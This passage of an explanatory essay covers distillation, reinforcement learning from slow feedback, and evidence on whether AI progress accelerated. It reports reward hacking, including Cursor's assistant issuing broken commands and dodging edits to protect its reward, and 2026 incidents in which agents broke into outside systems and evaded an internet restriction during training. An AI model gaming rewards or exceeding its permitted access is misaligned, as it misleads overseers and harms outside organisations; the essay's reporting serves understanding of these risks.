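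The developers of Qwen3 compared this method with reinforcement learning, starting in both cases from a small model that had already imitated a teacher's solutions. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces their results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
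| Distillation on the student's own attempts | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation reached higher scores with a tenth of the computing. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab started with a model that had learned to imitate 400,000 solutions and scored 60% on the same AIME. About 150 steps of distillation on the model's own attempts raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by imitating more finished solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computing. The higher figure includes the computing the teacher would need to write those solutions. The company extrapolated the estimate from the trend of earlier scores and didn't run the additional training.

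The method is less widely useful than these ratios suggest. The student learns to act like the teacher, so training doesn't directly reward it for finding anything better. The teacher's scores can also favour useful tokens only if the student already produces them occasionally, so Thinking Machines Lab first trains students on examples when they lack the necessary knowledge.

### Expensive discoveries and cheap copies

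Training ten small reasoning models with reinforcement learning, at 17,920 GPU-hours each, would take 179,200 GPU-hours. Distilling all ten from a teacher model at the Qwen3 rate would take 18,000. A developer who chose distillation could therefore use about 161,000 GPU-hours to improve the teacher before the two plans required the same computing power. This margin grows with the number of students.

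Copying also lowers the price of a skill for users. Epoch AI cites distillation as one reason the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. This weakens Ord's worry that reasoning models will stay expensive to run, though Epoch AI cautions that distilled models tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

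The typical model can therefore improve quickly even while the best model improves slowly, because one run that uses a lot of computing power can improve every model that learns from its results. The best model also improves if developers train the copies further, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 from R1-Zero's solutions. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a larger example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learned from more than ten teachers, each specialised in a different field. NVIDIA could train the specialists separately and then combine their skills in a single model.

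How far a discovery spreads depends on who has access to the teacher model. DeepSeek released R1 openly, so anyone with enough computing power could use it to write solutions for a student model to learn from, or to score the student's attempts. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which left competitors with much less to copy.

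## Learning where feedback is slow or hard to check

Distillation can only spread skills that some model has already learned. Reasoning models have learned their skills mostly from answer keys, proof checkers and software tests, which can check an answer within seconds or minutes. Most human work has no such check. Results can take months, and two good editors can disagree about the same article. How much reinforcement learning can speed up AI progress overall depends partly on how well it works when feedback is slow or experts disagree.

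### The case for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They think a fixed method for making artificial data won't replace it for long, because the system will outgrow the data it produces. Data from the system's own actions changes as the system improves, and can lead to discoveries that no human has recorded, such as a theorem nobody has proved before.

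They expect future systems to differ from today's chatbots in four ways:

- **Streams:** A system keeps learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise over many months, and accept a short-term setback for a long-term gain.
- **Actions:** A system operates software, sensors and laboratory equipment directly, as well as exchanging text with a user.
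- **Rewards:** Measured consequences replace the opinions of raters.
- **Reasoning:** A system tests its ideas against the world, and may develop ways of thinking that don't resemble human language.

To support the last point, they imagine models trained on the human reasoning of earlier periods. A model from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments, and a model that only copies their reasoning can't run any.

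A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant. If its reward depended only on the user's daily steps, it might keep recommending walks to someone with an injured knee. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a neural network that combines several measurements to suit the user's stated goal. For "improve my fitness", these could include heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant would be trained on the measurements, and the network would be adjusted based on the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of automatic learning. They concede that this doesn't guarantee the assistant will pursue what the user wants.

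The essay is more convincing about the limits of human data than about how soon experience will replace it. Silver and Sutton say progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" but cite no measurement. Their main examples of success come from games, mathematics and code, where feedback is fast and exact. They also acknowledge that trials of a new drug will still take time, and suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

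### How delay slows the loop

Suppose a system needs a million attempts to learn a task, and its developers run 10,000 copies at once. Each copy then makes 100 attempts, one after another. The whole set takes 100 hours if each attempt lasts an hour, but about eight years if each lasts a month.

With a million copies, all the month-long attempts would finish within a month. But they would all come from the same version of the system, so none could build on what the others had found. Reinforcement learning usually works in rounds, in which the system makes a batch of attempts, learns from them and tries again. If training needs *N* attempts of length *d* in *U* rounds, and *M* copies run at once, it takes about

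$$T = d \times \max\left(\frac{N}{M},\; U\right)$$

Extra copies reduce the first quantity in the brackets but not the second. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated its 5.3 million attempts in about 650 rounds of 8,192.

| Length of an attempt | A million attempts on 10,000 copies, ignoring rounds | 650 rounds with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 11 hours |
| 1 hour | 4 days | 27 days |
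| 1 day | 100 days | 1.8 years |
| 1 month | 8 years | 54 years |

A million month-long attempts add up to about 83,000 years of experience. Many copies of the software could gather that experience in parallel, and the copies may be cheap, but each may also need its own patient, classroom or building site.

A system can learn sooner if it predicts a result instead of only waiting for it. Silver and Sutton want to revive temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that do this. Suppose a tutoring system gives a pupil a 40% chance of passing an exam in June. After a lesson in March, the pupil does well in a quiz, and the prediction rises to 55%. The system can treat the 15-point rise as feedback on the lesson, three months before the exam. It still needs the results of earlier exams to learn which quiz scores matter. The early feedback will also mislead the system if the quiz rewards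 memorising and the exam doesn't.

### Rewards without a verifier

A language model can write an essay in a minute, but no simple program can decide whether the essay is good. For such tasks, developers use a grader, often another language model. The grader may give one overall mark or score the essay against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are each worth points.

If a user asks what to take for a headache, a rubric could give five points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, three for a safe dose and two for plain language. An answer that leaves out the dose but meets the other criteria gets seven points out of ten, or a reward of 0.7. GRPO can compare this reward with those of other answers to the same question, as it does in mathematics.

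A rubric breaks a vague judgement into smaller ones that a grader can make more reliably. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and her colleagues at Scale AI trained a model with rubrics, and it did better on a medical test than a copy trained on a single overall mark. But the test also used rubrics and a language-model grader, so some of the gain may have come from learning to write answers that such graders score highly, even when they are no better.

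Random mistakes by a grader mostly slow learning, because they average out over many attempts. A mistake that consistently favours one behaviour does more harm, because training makes that behaviour more common. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 99% of the time and succeeds in a fifth of those cases. In the remaining 1%, it uses a trick that achieves nothing but always fools the grader.

| | Measured success | Real success |
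|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| If training makes the trick universal | 100% | 0% |

The headache rubric has a similar weakness because it deducts no points for irrelevant warnings. A model could learn to list as many dangerous illnesses as it can, which would frighten users without lowering its score.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to predict its scores. They then trained a language model to please the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score *R* rose at first and then fell, following the curve

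$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model. Early in training, higher scores reflect better answers. Past the peak, further gains in score come mostly from exploiting the reward model's errors.

When the score is flawed, more computing power helps only until the model learns to exploit it. Developers can stop training before that point, penalise the model for changing too much, or keep correcting the grader. DeepSeek tried to stop early with R1's preference rewards.

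### Robots that practise

A robot works in the real world, but many of its tasks take only minutes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence used practice to improve robots that fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The policy takes in camera images and an instruction and produces arm movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of mostly human demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of the chosen task. Practice adds four steps, which the company can repeat:

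1. The robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, a person takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how much longer the robot needs to succeed. The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty for failure.
3. The program uses these predictions to label each action. An action counts as positive if it worked out sufficiently better than predicted, and human corrections always count as positive.
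4. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the label is set to positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that helped.

The policy update is therefore a form of imitation, and the reward affects training through the labels. The network's predictions also give feedback during an attempt, for example when the robot drops a shirt.

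| Task | Practice in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts on four robots, without corrections | 50% more items per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them | Twice as many boxes per hour, after a drop in the first round |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts, without corrections | 97% success |

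Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and on a more varied laundry task, compared with the model that had learned from demonstrations.

An attempt counted as a success only if the robot folded a T-shirt within 200 seconds. At 200 seconds each, 300 attempts take about 17 hours of robot time. R1-Zero needed millions of attempts, but it was learning to solve many different problems, and each attempt gave it only one reward. The robots practised one task that they could already do fairly often, and they received feedback on individual movements. Their results show that real practice can quickly improve a model that is close to competent, but they are little evidence of how fast practice could teach a robot many new skills.

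People still had to judge the attempts, correct some of them and put the objects back for the next try, all of which Amin and colleagues list as obstacles to full automation. The robots also explored little, relying mainly on random variation and human corrections to find new solutions. Physical Intelligence has since described a method for delicate movements, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw, that needs only minutes or hours of real practice.

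### A coding assistant retrained on its users

Software companies can collect real feedback at a much larger scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding assistant on its users' reactions. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model and tests whether it has become worse in unexpected ways. If the tests go well, users get the new version. A round takes about five hours, so 650 rounds would take about four and a half months.

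Cursor also trains the assistant in artificial coding environments. These reproduce a computer accurately, but Jackson and colleagues say the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Training on live sessions avoids that problem.

In a test that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't say how many rounds of training they took or how much training in artificial environments would have achieved with the same computing power. The measures may also be close to the rewards used in training.

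The assistant found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work:

- Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model gave an invalid command. The model learned to give broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor then began to count these commands as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

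Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when the assistant doesn't help them. That protects against failures users can see, but if an accepted edit contains a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year, the model will have received a good reward for it hundreds of training rounds earlier.

Users now typically respond within an hour of an edit. As assistants take on longer tasks, Cursor expects to wait several hours or more for each response, though the user will then be judging finished work. Longer attempts also make it harder to tell which actions led to the reward. When it introduced Composer 2.5, Cursor wrote that a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

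### Learning in the weights and learning in notes

Cursor's assistant and the robots learn by changing their parameters, also called weights. A language model can also learn while its weights stay fixed, by using what it has read or written earlier in its *context*, the text it can take into account at one time. For example, an agent might try a command, see that it fails, and write a note not to use it again. Silver and Sutton count both ways of learning as learning from experience.

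A note can help after a single observation, but it uses some of the limited space in the context, and the agent loses the lesson if it loses the note. When the context fills up, software usually replaces the older part with a summary. This step, called compaction, can drop important details. A lesson in the weights is available to every copy of the model and needs no space in the context, but it usually takes many attempts to learn, and learning it can damage other skills. Amin and colleagues started every round from the pre-trained model and trained it on all the data collected so far, because this helped prevent the policy from drifting.

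Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether keeping notes was enough for models to master an unfamiliar game. The researchers chose Earthborne Rangers, a card-based adventure game obscure enough that models probably hadn't memorised how to play it. Three leading models played the same opening section up to 30 times, with the rulebook, a card database and a place for notes. The researchers told them that only the last fifth of the games would count.

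Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced human player reached. The models were particularly bad at handling fatigue, a basic danger that removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, and one who plays at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and didn't learn to lose fewer.

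The models also explored too little. They could choose from 32 basic types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so better notes would have solved only part of the problem. However, a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

*EdgeBench* (2026), which ByteDance published a week later, points the other way. It gave agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and formal mathematics. The agents could test their work and submit it repeatedly for a score. Opus 4.8's average score across all the tasks rose from 39.0 after two hours to 51.3 after twelve. The average followed the same kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, with working time in place of training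 compute.

Scores can also rise because more tries give more chances of a lucky result. To separate this from learning, ByteDance compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1. Some of that difference may come from saved work instead of lessons learned, because the agent in the continuous run kept its files as well as its experience, while each two-hour run on a large programming task had to start again from the original code.

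This may also explain why the same models improved in *EdgeBench* but not in the board game. An agent that repairs a program can keep each improvement and work on the next fault. In one task, GPT-5.5 tried to reconstruct a published gravitational-wave analysis. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, but together the improvements raised that score from 42.8 to 67.0. Each game of Earthborne Rangers starts over, so a player has to draw general lessons from experience and apply them in new situations.

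ByteDance also reports that agents are learning faster with each generation. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, it measured how many points each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and across the leading models it doubled roughly every three months. A model that is better at programming or science would also gain more in two hours, even if it used feedback no more skilfully, so the trend probably reflects improvements in both subject ability and the use of feedback.

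Newer models have begun to improve at the board game too. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page compares a model's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it plays only two. At first, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. Runs of 18 games added little more. An outside audit had found that the way the test handled notes and compaction held the models back, so these figures may understate how much the models can learn.

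The highest scores are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player in the study had used the same card, so this was legitimate play. But the card let players avoid many of the difficulties the test was meant to measure, and Epoch AI banned it.

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, also provides evidence of fast learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model took fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. The July result therefore no longer describes the leading models, although gains in games and puzzles don't show how well they would learn a job over several months.

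### Simulated worlds or the real one

Silver and Sutton wrote their essay together but have since founded companies that are betting on different kinds of experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on simulated worlds. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, 2026). Three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which practised in the video game StarCraft II.

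A simulator can remove most of the delay. If it runs a thousand times faster than reality, a month passes in 43 minutes, and 10,000 copies can make a million month-long attempts in three days instead of the eight years they would need in real time. But a policy may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, just as it exploits a flawed grader. Chess can be simulated without such errors, but nobody can yet simulate a patient or a classroom with similar accuracy, and building such a simulator would require slow measurements of real patients or classrooms.

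Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, want agents to learn constantly from the real world. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need constant correction.

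Current neural networks are poorly suited to this. Learning something new can overwrite what they already know, and after long training they may also become worse at learning. In 2023 Sutton and his colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of image categories apart, one pair after another. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, preserved the ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a small share of the least useful units to random values. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. The networks in these tests were tiny compared with the trillion-parameter system that Oak Lab wants to build.

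Constant learning would let an agent use each observation as soon as it arrives, without waiting for a training round, but it can't make the consequences arrive sooner. For a drug or a school curriculum, Oak Lab's agents would still depend on early predictions of the outcome, and Ineffable's would depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

### When agents reach real systems

In 2026, safety problems also began to interrupt training. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside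 chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training in which its most capable models used tools.

Pre-training had never caused this kind of interruption. A network learning from stored text takes no actions, so its developers don't have to contain it during training.

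## Whether AI progress sped up, and how much reinforcement learning explains

The best models' scores kept rising despite the pauses of 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on a widely used measure of overall AI capability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Scores have risen every year since 2023, so a new record doesn't show that progress has sped up. On most measures, progress did speed up in 2024, around when the first reasoning models appeared. But several other things changed in the same months, and reinforcement learning explains some parts of the speed-up better than others.

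### The capabilities index and the time horizon

A single benchmark, or set of test problems, can track progress for only a few years. Early models solve almost none of the problems, and later ones solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a formula of this kind:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

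Here *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of test *j* that model *i* should get right, *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's ability, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the test's difficulty, and *a<sub>j</sub>* sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a<sub>j</sub>* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. The fit estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results. Models tested on both an old test and a new one let the fit place the two tests on the same scale.

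The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

METR measures progress in working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR timed people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

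$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The chance of success *p* falls as the human working time *t* rises, and it is 50% when *t* equals the horizon *h*. The constant *β* sets how steeply it falls. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the work takes a human, and the model may take much more or less time. The estimate's margin of error ran from under 2 hours to about 20 hours.

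Horizons grow by multiplying, so researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale. A constant doubling time then appears as a straight line, and progress counts as accelerating only if the doubling time gets shorter.

### Eight curves tested on later models

The most careful test for a speed-up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the scores *y* over time *t*:

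| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant pace |
| Two lines | One line for reasoning models and one for the others | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Line with an optional bend | One or two joined segments | At most one change of pace |
| Logarithmic acceleration | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Pace rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Pace rises steadily |
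| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with *p* above 1 | Pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Scores become infinite on a particular date |

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later scores. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time, to the end of the data. The main criterion was the prediction error over the six months after each fitting period.

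More frequent model releases can also look like faster progress. To check for this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in the days between record-setting models with a steadily rising score. The main conclusions held in all four.

Progress on three of the measures sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the other models. Several upward-bending curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the results don't establish the exact shape of the acceleration.

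Progress on WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single trend line predicted the scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code for each task, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But the WeirdML index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

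The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a verifier can supply the reward. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the effect should be strongest in those fields. The average speed-up across everything people want from AI may therefore be smaller.

### The trends through 2026

Epoch AI updated the ECI lines with data up to September 2026. The record rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The lines are based on only 13 and 10 models, respectively. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the slower line has no later data.

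The steeper slope accounts for about four-fifths of the gap projected for November 2026, and the initial jump accounts for the rest. When reasoning models appeared, their line stood at 137.3 points and the other at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. Extended to November 2026, the lines reach about 168 and 146, a gap of 22 points.

METR's time horizons show a speed-up of similar size. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In March it corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months.

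This measure has since become less useful for judging the newest models. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by the spring. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described rapid progress that was getting harder to measure.

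### Ordinary and reasoning versions of one model

Trends can't separate causes that changed at the same time. Some developers have, however, released an ordinary version and a reasoning version of what is essentially the same model. Epoch AI's table gives these ECI scores, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 |
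| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 140.6 (137.4–142.4) | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.2 (124.3–136.9) | 136.2 (131.1–139.1) | 1.0 |

R1 came out less than a month after V3 and used the same base model. It scored 6.6 points higher, which equals about a year of progress at the older pace. The Qwen and Kimi gains are nearly as large, and the intervals don't overlap in any of these three pairs. Google's early thinking model gained only a point, with a very wide margin of error, so adding reasoning did not guarantee a large improvement.

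On METR's tasks, R1 gained much less. In data Epoch AI collected for an earlier analysis, V3 had a horizon of 18 minutes and R1 had a horizon of 27 minutes. At the older doubling time, that gain equals less than four months of progress, and the margins of error overlap heavily. METR's tasks require a series of actions, and R1's training mostly left out tasks of that kind.

These pairs measure the whole change from a chatbot to a reasoning model, including the extra run-time computing that longer answers use, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They may still understate that effect, because the ordinary versions had also benefited from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on solutions from an early R1 model, and when it updated V3 in March 2025, it said it had used reinforcement-learning techniques from R1. The updated V3 scored 137.1, which closed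 60% of the gap to the original R1.

The first three gains are close to the 4.7-point jump between Epoch AI's lines, so the change to reasoning models can plausibly explain the jump. The steeper slope is harder to explain this way. If reasoning training caused the whole increase in slope while ordinary models kept improving at their old rate, the gap between a model's reasoning and ordinary versions should have widened by about 8 points a year. The gap was no wider for Qwen in July 2025 than for DeepSeek in January.

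That comparison involves only a few developers, who may have spent less on reinforcement learning than the leading American companies did. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6. The 15-point gap would fit a widening effect, but the models may differ in more than their reasoning.

### The speed-up that seems to start before o1

The strongest objection to reinforcement learning as the cause is that progress appears to have sped up before OpenAI released o1-preview. In its earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the ECI record and chose the joining date that best fit the data. That date was 8 April 2024, five months before the release. The pace rose from 8.3 points a year before it to 15.5 after.

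| Estimate | Best value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after it | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Even the latest date in the interval falls before o1-preview was released. A bend is likely but not certain, because the two joined lines beat a single line in 80% to 90% of Epoch AI's resamples of the data, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters.

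The method can make the bend look earlier than it was, because it requires the two lines to meet. Suppose progress continued at the old pace until September 2024, when reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster pace. Joined lines can't jump, so the faster line has to start before September to reach the higher scores. In Epoch AI's later figures, the reasoning line extended backwards meets the other line in about February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. Joined lines could therefore produce a bend in April 2024 even if reasoning models caused the whole change. In the same analysis, the growth of METR's horizons also sped up later than April, by about 40% in October 2024.

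The scores of non-reasoning models are harder to explain away. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, a pace of about 11 points a year. In the 13 months before April 2024, the record had risen by only 1.4 points. Epoch AI's average of 6 points a year for these models covers a nearly flat year followed by a fast one.

The 90% intervals are wide, running from 123.0 to 128.8 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5. The gain is 6 points between the nearest ends of those intervals and 16 between the farthest. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so scores may have changed during the year before April 2024, even though it looks flat. Ordinary models probably improved faster in 2024, but how much faster is uncertain.

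Some of these models may have received reinforcement learning that their developers didn't advertise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was unusually good at programming for its time, and outside observers suspected that Anthropic had trained it by rewarding code that worked. This remains a guess for the models of mid-2024. If it is right, the early bend is evidence that reinforcement learning improved models before they began to write long chains of thought. Otherwise, pre-training or other methods also got better that year.

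### Other explanations for the faster pace

Ord divides the improvement of reasoning models into the gain at the old answer length and the further gain from longer answers, and concludes that longer answers account for most of the improvement. On this view, developers raised scores largely by using more computation each time someone runs a model.

But the division depends on the order of the steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary model scores 40%, and its reasoning version scores 50% when limited to equally short answers and 80% at full length. Ord's method attributes 10 points to training and 30 to run-time computing. If the ordinary model reaches only 45% at full length, counting longer answers first attributes 5 points to them and 35 to training. Most of the gain, 25 of the 40 points, appears only when training and longer answers are combined. Real comparisons have the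 same problem because a model gains little from extra tokens unless it has learned to use them, and reinforcement learning is one way to teach it that.

**Training computing.** The supply of chips did not start growing faster in 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since then, down from about sixfold in 2023. A developer could still have put more of its chips into a single model, but the matched pairs suggest this was not the main explanation. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only 18% more computing to train than V3. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-120b scored 140.7 in August 2025 with about a quarter of the computing estimated for GPT-4, which scored 126.2.

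A larger pre-training run still helped. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI presented as its largest model, scored 8 points higher than the latest version of GPT-4o. But o1, which came out two months before GPT-4.5, scored 5 points higher still.

Better training data could account for part of the faster pace among ordinary models in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B were nearly the same size and came out less than four months apart that year. The newer model learned from 18 trillion tokens instead of 7 trillion and scored 129.1 instead of 125.3, although the margins of error overlap. More data also takes more computing, and the two effects can't be separated here. Microsoft's Phi-4, which learned largely from artificial text and problems, scored 131.0 in December 2024 with only 14 billion parameters. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Phi-4 was a reasoning model.

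**Tests that suit reinforcement learning.** AI skills may improve faster on benchmarks than in ordinary work, because benchmarks and reinforcement learning both favour tasks that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with records of real research work inside OpenAI. He finds that the length of task agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

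OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update gives success rates for tasks its agents tried to complete on their own:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These levels support Naam. By METR's measure, the best models had passed a 12-hour horizon early in the year, while OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The rate of improvement supports him less. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could manage at those fairly low success rates had more than doubled in seven months. Benchmarks have clearly overstated what agents can do in real research, but it isn't clear that they have overstated the pace of improvement by as much.

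### AI systems that speed up research

AI models now help build their successors, which could speed up progress whatever the training method, but this help came too late to explain much of the change in 2024. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR gives reasons to suspect that these estimates are too high.

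From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

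The comparison period began in March 2024, so most of it came after progress had already sped up. The speed-up METR found is therefore a second one.

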